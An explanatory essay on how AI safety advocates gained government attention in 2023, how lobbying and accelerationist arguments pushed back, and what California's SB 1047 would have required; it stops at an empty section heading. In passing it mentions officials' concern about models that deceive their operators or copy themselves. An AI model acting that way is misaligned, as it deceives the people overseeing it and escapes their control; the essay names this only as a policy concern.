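# The political backlash against AI safety and the retreat of government attention in 2025

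## Safety advocates' gains in 2023 and what makes a gain last

In 2023 several governments, especially those of the United States and the United Kingdom, began to treat severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of public policy. Ministers and presidents listened to people who had worried about such harm for years, many of them in small charities and university institutes. Much of that support then faded. Technology companies and investors lobbied against new rules, the governor of California vetoed a safety bill in 2024, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the British and American governments renamed their safety institutes and changed their priorities. Some of the attention returned in 2026, after AI models with strong hacking abilities appeared and voters turned against the industry. Whether the influence gained in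 2023 lasted depends a good deal on the form it took.

Many of the people involved came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a central moral priority because future people matter as much as people alive now and may vastly outnumber them. These altruists, meaning people and organisations that work on AI risk to benefit others, now and in the future, belong to a wider group of safety advocates, who press governments to guard against severe harm from advanced AI. That group also includes company executives and computer scientists with no particular interest in moral philosophy.

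Altruists with limited money look for leverage, which is how much one more unit of money or work changes an outcome. Government policy on a young technology seemed to offer a lot of leverage. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism (now called Coefficient Giving), told applicants to a fellowship programme that US policy would shape the course of AI and biotechnology, and that managing their long-term effects was among its top priorities. Some philosophers ask whether the present is an unusually influential time, a "hinge of history", which would give altruists a reason to spend now rather than save for later. But a policy gain also varies in durability, which is how likely it is to stay in force, or to keep its effect, as governments and public attention change. A small grant that helps secure a policy may have enormous leverage in the year it is made and no effect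 after the next election.

### The gains of 2023

The first was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute, which Fortune (2023) placed among the most vocal organisations calling for regulation of AI. Open Philanthropy provided part of its funding, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. The letter eventually drew 31,810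 signatures. No leading laboratory paused and no government forced one to, but the letter introduced the idea of stopping to people who had never heard it.

A much shorter text followed on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called reducing it a global priority. The sentence made no specific demands, which probably helps explain who signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders did not sign. In the announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of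 opinions considered respectable in public debate.

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone trying to steal the model would need. They also promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits, and to give users a way to recognise AI-generated content. The fact sheet does not provide for penalties or an inspector. The administration presented the pledges as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation.

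First, President Biden signed the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence on 30 October. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Stanford HAI's *AI Ethics and Public Service* reported that Biden also wanted an "AI Talent Surge" to bring technical staff into federal service, and that the organisers of a student fellowship hoped to contribute to it.

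Later that week, the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They also left themselves room by agreeing that each country's approach might differ with its circumstances and that regulation should be "pro-innovation". The legal scholar Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls the declaration a political commitment, meaning that no court can hold a signatory to it.

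The summit also produced organisations. On 2 November Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned a temporary Frontier AI Taskforce, which had begun with £100 million, into the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It would test models before and after release, but companies would provide access voluntarily. Companies could easily welcome an institute that had no power to block their models. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind praised the plan in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, as did Nick Clegg of Meta, whose company's leaders had not signed the extinction statement in May.

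The American counterpart, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, dates from the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in a press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), that the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help write standards for testing them and support the department's duties under the new executive order.

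Another gain consisted of policy jobs, so it attracted less notice at first. In January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for a technology policy fellowship with fifteen fellows, or about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some host organisations and the cost of running the programme. Five fellows worked inside government: one in a senator's office, one with a Senate subcommittee and three in federal departments or agencies, including the Defense Department. The other ten went to think tanks and similar bodies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* described how, by late 2023, a new nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service was arranging placements of one or two years in Senate offices, committees, departments and think tanks, with Open Philanthropy as its initial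 funder. Press coverage attacking this funding quickly followed.

People disagree about how much of this the altruists brought about. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made the technology familiar to politicians within weeks. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, called its release a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to the institute's founding paper. Her government also wanted Britain to be a hub for safety research, and expected safer systems to speed up adoption. In Washington, several of the July promises, such as research on bias and privacy, matched the concerns of consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, whom Vice President Harris had met that same month. The altruists' influence is easier to see in the content of the policies than in their timing. One of British officials' four early priorities for testing was loss of control, including models that deceive their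 operators or copy themselves. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "alignment with human intent". AI safety researchers had used that language for years, while few officials had. The 2023 summit probably would not have happened without ChatGPT, but it might have happened without the altruists, with a different agenda.

### Who can undo each gain

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament passed a statute in 2023 on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Each gain came through a signature, an announcement or a grant, which is largely why so many could arrive within eight months. Bypassing the legislature also made the gains easy to reverse, though some were much easier than others. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to reverse, with a statute for comparison.

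| Form | Gain of 2023 | Who can undo it | How fast | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Pause letter, extinction statement | Nobody has to; it binds no one | Interest can fade in weeks | None |
| Voluntary pledge | White House commitments | Each company, for itself | At once | Bad publicity, if outsiders notice |
| Summit declaration | Bletchley Declaration | Each government, for itself | At once, by inaction | Some diplomatic embarrassment |
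| Executive order | Order of 30 October | The president or any successor | One day | Low if the successor's voters dislike it |
| Agency programme | UK and US institutes | Ministers or department heads; the legislature through the budget | Days for a name or mission, months for a staff | Lost expertise, complaints from partners |
| Private grant | Policy fellows | The funder, or each host office | Usually when a placement ends | Low for a host under criticism |
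| Statute | None | Congress and the president together | Usually months or years | Recorded votes and scarce legislative time |

A pledge is weaker than it looks, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has broken it. Anyone can check for a watermark, but outsiders will not learn that a company shortened or skipped a safety test unless an employee talks, so the company may never face bad publicity. Governments can similarly drop a summit declaration by not acting on it.

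An executive order has legal force, and officials must carry it out while it stands. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a legal primer for the US Congress, describes such orders as impermanent unless Congress acts, since a later president can generally revoke them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) recounts how one order was repeatedly reversed. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed him in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Obama reversed the younger Bush in January 2009. Each reversal came within weeks of a change of party in the White House. A transition team can draft a new order before the inauguration, and the order can take effect before it appears in the official gazette.

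That example involves an issue that divides the parties, so it does not represent all executive orders. President Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces by executive order in 1948, and no successor brought segregation back. A policy's form affects how easily it can be reversed, but that ease matters only if a later president wants to reverse it. Inertia also helps orders survive. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, remarked in 2008 that future presidents would have to repeal an order "or live with" it. Safety advocates who relied on the 2023 order were therefore betting either that the 2024 election would go their way or that AI safety would stay out of partisan disputes.

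A safer route was available through Congress, which can write the substance of an executive order into law, as Richards explains, or ratify an order after a president has issued it. Repeal then needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and most bills need sixty votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Opponents of a repeal can block it at many points, just as opponents of the original law could. A statute can still have little effect if Congress denies it funding or an unwilling administration enforces it weakly.

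The two institutes sit in between. Both were created by executive decision, so the people in charge could rename or redirect them without a vote. The American institute was also vulnerable because some of its duties came from the executive order, which a president could revoke. But revoking the order would not by itself dismiss the staff, and NIST is established in statute and funded by Congress. The UK government described its institute as permanent and promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute kept showing that it needed that much public money. A later minister could therefore cut the funding without formally breaking the promise.

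### Attention, formal rules and working capacity

How long the gains of 2023 would last depended on what kind of gains they were, as well as how easily they could be reversed. They fell into three kinds, attention, formal rules and working capacity, each of which can grow or fade without the others. Attention is the time and concern that officials, journalists and voters give to a subject. Formal rules set out what someone must do or has promised to do. Working capacity is the trained staff, working tests, computers and access to companies' models that allow a government to act.

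The open letters brought only attention, which is hard to measure. In September 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement has collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, although the American and British governments were moving away from safety that year. Signing takes a minute, so the total is weak evidence of how much anyone cares, but it does suggest that public and official concern can move in opposite directions.

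A rule can be in place without having any effect. In his first week as president, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility. The facility was still open fifteen years later, when the Congressional Research Service wrote about the case.

Institutional capacity takes longer to build, but it can outlast the political interest that funded it and the rule that required it. Within months of the summit, the British AI Safety Institute had two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations. A year after the executive order, the U.S. Department of Commerce had a staffed American institute and a safety consortium of about 280 members. NIST had named Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher well known for his work on alignment, as its head of AI safety. Researchers like these keep their testing skills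 even if their institute is renamed. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute and sits in the Cabinet Office, but its stated mission is still to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By Rachovitsa's count, seven more countries set up institutes in the two years after the British one, and no single government can close them all. But capacity declines if researchers leave for better-paid jobs in industry, and an institute that depends on voluntary access can test only what companies agree to show it.

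The fellows are a more scattered form of capacity, spread over dozens of offices, and no single order can reach them all. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reported that 100% of former fellows stayed in policy or public service. But Founders Pledge was arguing for donations to Horizon, and fellows can stay in Washington without changing any decisions there. The programme has at least survived the change of government. In the summer of 2026 Horizon was recruiting for its 2027 cohort and still offering places in federal agencies and Congress, and its network had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

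## Industry lobbying and accelerationist advocacy, 2023 to 2024

### From e/acc to the Little Tech Agenda

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was part of the organised opposition to the safety advocates and began as a joke at effective altruism's expense. Accelerationism is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that most limits on it do more harm than good. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced e/acc in a May 2022 tweet, which The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes. In a conversation recorded in March 2023, *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that he and his friends had decided to "troll" the effective altruists with the name. Marc Andreessen, the "pmarca" of the title and a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, soon gave the movement a much larger audience. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume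 Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, according to the Wikipedia article *Effective accelerationism*.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) based effective accelerationism (e/acc) on a theory drawn from physics. They argued that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and turn it into entropy, that life is matter that has become good at this, and that intelligence speeds the process up. They described capitalism as a further form of intelligence, since competing firms find uses for resources that no planner would have found. They argued that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system and make rules that suppress the variety a civilisation needs to adapt. They concluded that society should let markets discover what a new technology is good for, and contrasted this with the "anti-AGI factions" of effective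 altruism (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in every area). They also disclaimed any special loyalty to biological life.

Effective accelerationism's thermodynamic argument is weakest where it infers what people ought to want from what the universe favours. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, called this the naturalistic fallacy and complained that supporters answered only that fighting the universe is pointless. But the argument about markets and planners does not need the thermodynamics, which most supporters probably never cared about. A contributor to LessWrong, in *What is up with e/acc*, described most supporters as apolitical people who like new technology and see someone who wants to slow AI much as they would see someone who wanted to ban penicillin.

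Andreessen published his own version, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), on 16 October 2023, two weeks before President Biden signed the executive order. He kept the emphasis on markets but left out most of the physics. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, and he began his list of "patron saints" with the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord, ahead of Adam Smith. He also wrote that techno-optimism was a material philosophy, not a political one. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disagreed the next day, and the firm's conduct soon supported Meyer's view. In December, Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz announced that they would fund "techno-optimist" candidates. *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just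 Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) recounts that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees by the following July, although most of it went to a committee that fights for the cryptocurrency industry.

The firm made its demands of government clearer on 5 July 2024, when Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups and promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who did not, whatever their party. Besides AI policy, they complained about the treatment of blockchain companies, blocked acquisitions and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they said would kill venture capital. Karpf took this mix of complaints as evidence that the agenda served Andreessen and Horowitz's own investments. It clearly did, though that doesn't settle whether their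 arguments about AI were any good. A columnist at Broadband Breakfast later advised readers who wanted to know how Donald Trump would govern to study the agenda rather than anything Trump or his campaign had said.

### The case for speed, and the replies

Andreessen claimed that deaths AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, are "a form of murder". This is an argument about expected lives, which can be checked with rough numbers. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more of them than it would lose only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% should therefore reject the delay, while someone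 who puts it at 5% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a fiftieth of it should accept, because the risk would fall by 0.1 points.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the risk is and how much of it extra time would remove. According to the LessWrong contributor, many e/acc supporters think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the lives saved would far outnumber the expected deaths. Longtermists also count future generations, which lowers the threshold far below 0.075 points. Safety advocates can also reply that little of what they won in 2023 delayed anything, since the pause letter did not lead to a pause. Testing a model before release or reporting on it to the government takes much less time than a pause would, so arguments about the harm of delay are weaker against those measures.

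Competition with China gave the accelerationists an argument that appealed well beyond Silicon Valley. They argued that American law binds only American laboratories, so if Chinese developers are close behind, a slowdown in California moves the frontier to a country where American safety advocates have no influence. Andreessen warned that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals. Safety advocates answer that a system nobody can control endangers whoever builds it, and that a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety. They also favour some measures that help in a race, such as protecting model weights from theft. These replies work well for testing and security, but they justify a long pause only if China pauses too. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but the declaration doesn't commit any country to stopping.

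Open-source developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and alter the model. *AI for Startups*, a joint statement that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) signed later in 2024, credits open models with giving academics and small companies access to technology that only large firms could build, and with letting outsiders check it. The argument against holding developers responsible for every later use of a model is that open-source developers would find such a rule very hard to obey, because they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Compliance also has fixed costs, and a team of lawyers that takes a negligible share of Google's payroll may be a tenth of a startup's.

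Most safety advocates would exempt small developers by applying rules only above a certain amount of training computation or spending, as Biden's order did when it asked for reports on only the largest models. This largely addresses the concern about startups, but it does less for open source because some of the largest models, including Meta's, are open. Because no one can recall published weights, open-source developers see liability for later misuse as unfair, while safety advocates see testing before publication as more important.

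The shortage of evidence was another problem for safety advocates. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing a House task force on AI and had changed his mind. He told Politico, in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024), that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, and that he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop. This was a reasonable request. The extinction statement showed that eminent scientists were worried, but it described no mechanism and set no threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. Safety advocates reply that nobody can collect statistics on a catastrophe that has not happened, and that ignorance is a reason to make companies test their models and report the results. This is a good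 argument for rules that produce information, but a much weaker one for licences or bans, which were the kind of proposals Lieu's doubts damaged most.

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend rules, or the officials who enforce them, to their own advantage. Andreessen and Horowitz described incumbents who become dominant and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by asking for regulation that no newcomer can afford. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed licences for powerful models to a Senate panel in May 2023. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher with no stake in venture capital, also warned in Politico that licensing could help leading firms towards a monopoly.

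Politico reported in 2024 that IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign against AI safety rules. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had joined it, along with Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Opposition from such large companies is evidence against the claim that regulatory capture explained most of the push for safety rules, since in that case they should have been lobbying for the rules. The capture argument remains a sound objection to licensing, where an official decides who may enter the market, but it applies much less to duties that begin only at a size no startup has reached.

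### Politico and the altruists' network

Effective altruists came under scrutiny in October 2023, the same month the manifesto appeared, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute. According to a summary by Fortune (2023), the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Bordelon went on to write a series, according to a reader's list, *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*.

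Open Philanthropy had publicly announced its grants, and Horizon had announced its fellows. Bordelon added the interpretation that the fellows belonged to a network that pushed Washington towards remote dangers, and that leading AI companies with ties to the network stood to gain. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that the AI industry was inserting staff into Congress who might write the laws on AI, and called this a conflict of interest.

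A spokesman for Open Philanthropy denied that it had any part in screening or placing the fellows, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Horizon said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or select for ideology, and its fellows worked for members of both parties. These answers address the suspicion that a donor was directing congressional staff, but not the effect of self-selection. A fellowship whose main funder worries about the long-term effects of AI will attract applicants who share that worry, even if no interviewer asks about it. But placing fellows in congressional offices does not ensure legislation, and Congress passed no statute on frontier models even though all three of Schumer's allies had a fellow.

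The argument that long-term risk would distract from present harms was stronger than the claim of a conspiracy. Congress can give only a little time to any one subject. Rules on discrimination, privacy or working conditions would cost companies money on products they already sell, whereas talk of extinction concerns products they have not built, so a company can join in cheaply and look responsible. Fortune summarized the critics' fear as being that long-term risk would divert Congress from immediate rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms".

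If that had happened, one would expect safety laws to have passed while the others stalled, but Congress passed neither kind. The White House pledges had covered both kinds of concern, and campaigners later found them easy to combine. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, opened with Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about both human extinction and lost jobs, then discussed chatbots' part in suicides. It is still quite possible that the two concerns competed for senators' attention in the autumn of 2023, though this would be hard to detect afterwards.

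The coverage hurt effective altruists because it reached people who otherwise agreed on little. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described Open Philanthropy as left-wing, while critics on the left considered it friendly to the industry. Effective altruists had offered politicians disinterested expertise, but politicians who accepted it now had to expect questions about who was paying for it.

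### How much lobbying grew

Federal lobbyists must report every quarter who pays them, how much, and which issues they worked on. Researchers search these reports for mentions of AI and count the results. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found in *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* that over 350 organisations lobbied on AI in the first nine months of 2023, more than twice the figure for all of 2022. Henshall's *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (2024) gave the full-year figures for 2022 and 2023, and TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gave the 2024 figure. Tanglis and O'Grady counted individual lobbyists instead of organisations.

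| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | – | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 451 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | 3,570 | 26% |

The totals depend on the search terms. An earlier Public Citizen report, which The Hill covered, found 566 clients in 2023, up from 272 in 2022. The later report also searched for data centres and autonomous vehicles, although 90% of the lobbyists it counted for 2025 had mentioned AI itself. Every count shows a jump in 2023, but growth then slowed. The Financial Times counted over 500 organisations in the first half of 2025, about as many as in the same months of 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*.

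Spending by individual companies is easier to interpret for some than for others.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | over $10 million | about $24.3 million | $26.29 million |
| Nvidia | about $0.6 million | $0.64 million | $4.95 million |
| OpenAI | first lobbyists in November | about $1.8 million | $2.99 million |
| Anthropic | – | first lobbying in March | $3.1 million |
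| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95 million | $1.8 million | $1.49 million in part of the year |

The 2024 and 2025 figures for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, or are calculated from the growth rates and totals it gives. Nvidia's 2023 figure, which includes December 2022, has the same source, while Meta's comes from Henshall. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives the date Anthropic started lobbying, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives its 2025 total. The American Bazaar reported the sums for Andreessen Horowitz. OpenSecrets counted 3 lobbyists for OpenAI in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

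Lobbying spending has continued to grow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $37 million on lobbying between the start of 2024 and September 2026, roughly half of it in 2026 alone, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). AI companies and their leaders gave far more to election groups before the 2026 midterms. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traced more than $180 million in such contributions. The recipients included super PACs, which may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates.

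### What the filings can and cannot show

These tables do not measure resistance to safety rules, because a lobbyist who writes "artificial intelligence" on a form does not have to say which side the client is on. Music companies lobby on AI because they want stronger copyright protection against AI developers. Their trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Anthropic's lobbyists have worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Public Citizen's count also includes hospitals, retailers and arms manufacturers, and a hospital group that asks about medical software has no obvious reason to oppose tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

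Spending on AI lobbying is also hard to measure, because the law does not require anyone to divide a fee by issue. If a firm charges a client $100,000 for work on taxes, trade and AI, Bloomberg Government counts the whole sum as AI-related. Meta would have a large Washington office even without AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists privacy, content moderation, online safety and digital taxes among the biggest technology companies' concerns. Some of the growth in AI lobbying is existing work under a new label. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology lobbying group, told Bloomberg Government for *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone who used to lobby on technology policy has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

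The totals are also too low because companies pay consultants and public relations firms that never register as their lobbyists, and because a filing that mentions "energy infrastructure" may concern data centres. Companies' public statements are also a poor guide to what they want. Henshall found that many claimed to welcome regulation but took a different position in private.

The filings are more reliable on who lobbied. Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found that companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings in 2025. Unions, universities and advocacy groups shared the rest. A congressional office that wanted to hear about AI would mostly have heard from business, whatever its position. ABC News reported in *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that lobbyists liked to call this work "educating" Congress,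 and that both lawmakers and lobbyists pointed to the lack of movement on any AI bill as a sign that it had succeeded. But Congress fails to pass most bills, so lobbying may not be the reason these stalled.

### Wilson's prediction and the timing

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why some rules attract much more resistance than others by looking at who benefits and who bears the costs. If a policy's benefits and costs both spread across the public, he expected majoritarian politics, decided largely by general opinion. If both fall on small groups, those groups fight each other. A subsidy that everyone pays for and a few firms collect tends to pass quietly, because no taxpayer loses enough to object. AI safety rules are the reverse of such a subsidy, because their benefits spread across the public while their costs fall on a small group.

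Suppose a rule would be worth 50 cents to each of 330 million Americans and would cost five companies $10 million each. Its $165 million in benefits would exceed its $50 million cost. But few citizens would call a senator over 50 cents, while each company would gladly pay a lobbyist $1 million to save $10 million. James Q. Wilson thought such rules could pass through what he called entrepreneurial politics, in which someone takes up the public's cause and draws attention to it, often after a scandal or disaster. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s. In 2023, effective altruists took on that role for AI. The release of ChatGPT had drawn public attention as a disaster might have, and philanthropists provided the money that the rules' many beneficiaries would not. Because such advocates need to be trusted to speak for others, their funding was an obvious target for opponents.

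On this account, counter-mobilization (organised political action by those who expect to lose from another group's success) should stay weak while proposals are vague or voluntary and grow once a rule specifies who must do what. The leading laboratories' support for the extinction statement and the British institute fits this prediction, but the overall lobbying counts fit it badly. They were flat from 2020 to 2022 and then jumped in 2023, mostly before any binding rule existed. Of the 451 organisations that lobbied on AI that year, over 350 had done so by the end of September, a month before Biden's order. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made AI matter to every industry at once, and companies sought contracts and information in Washington as well as protection.

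The companies with the most to lose from regulation are better examples of lobbying in response to it. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, just after the executive order on AI, and had six times as many in 2024. Anthropic followed in March 2024. Andreessen Horowitz nearly doubled its lobbying spending in 2024, when Politico described the joint campaign against rules for frontier AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic were growing so fast that they would probably have opened Washington offices anyway.

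The year 2025 fits the theory poorly, because the number of lobbyists rose by 469 even though the order was gone. That was about half the increase of either previous year, so some of the pressure may have eased. But Nvidia's lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold, most likely because of controls on chip exports. By then companies were also asking the new administration for things they wanted, such as a federal override of state AI laws, which Wilson's account of costly rules does little to explain. National totals include lobbying done for too many different reasons to separate these explanations. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, allows a clearer test because companies had to take sides on one specific proposal.

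## California's SB 1047 and its veto in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. He said that he had drawn heavily on President Biden's executive order and was acting because Congress had not. He also called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill's core roughly matched the 2023 White House pledges on testing and protecting model weights, but it would also have let California's attorney general sue developers.

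### How the bill would have worked

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to what it called covered models. Until 2027, a model would be covered if its training both used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. A company could also become responsible for a covered model by fine-tuning one (training someone else's model further on new data), if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would change only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to a new model that cost $20 million to train, however dangerous it was.

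The duties concerned "critical harm", which legislators defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the act would be a crime when done by a person, and other, similarly severe threats to public safety. Developers would not be responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

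Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to shut down copies on other people's computers.

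Before release, the bill required the developer to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to work inside the company. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance every year. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance annually. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours.

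The bill's whistleblower provisions barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a violation or a dangerous model. They also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a covered model. It also called for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance and, if the legislature provided funding, a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

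Only the attorney general and employees seeking protection against retaliation could sue under the bill. A court could fine a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and the court could add damages. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A careful company would therefore have had a defence even if its model helped a terrorist.

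### A developer under SB 1047

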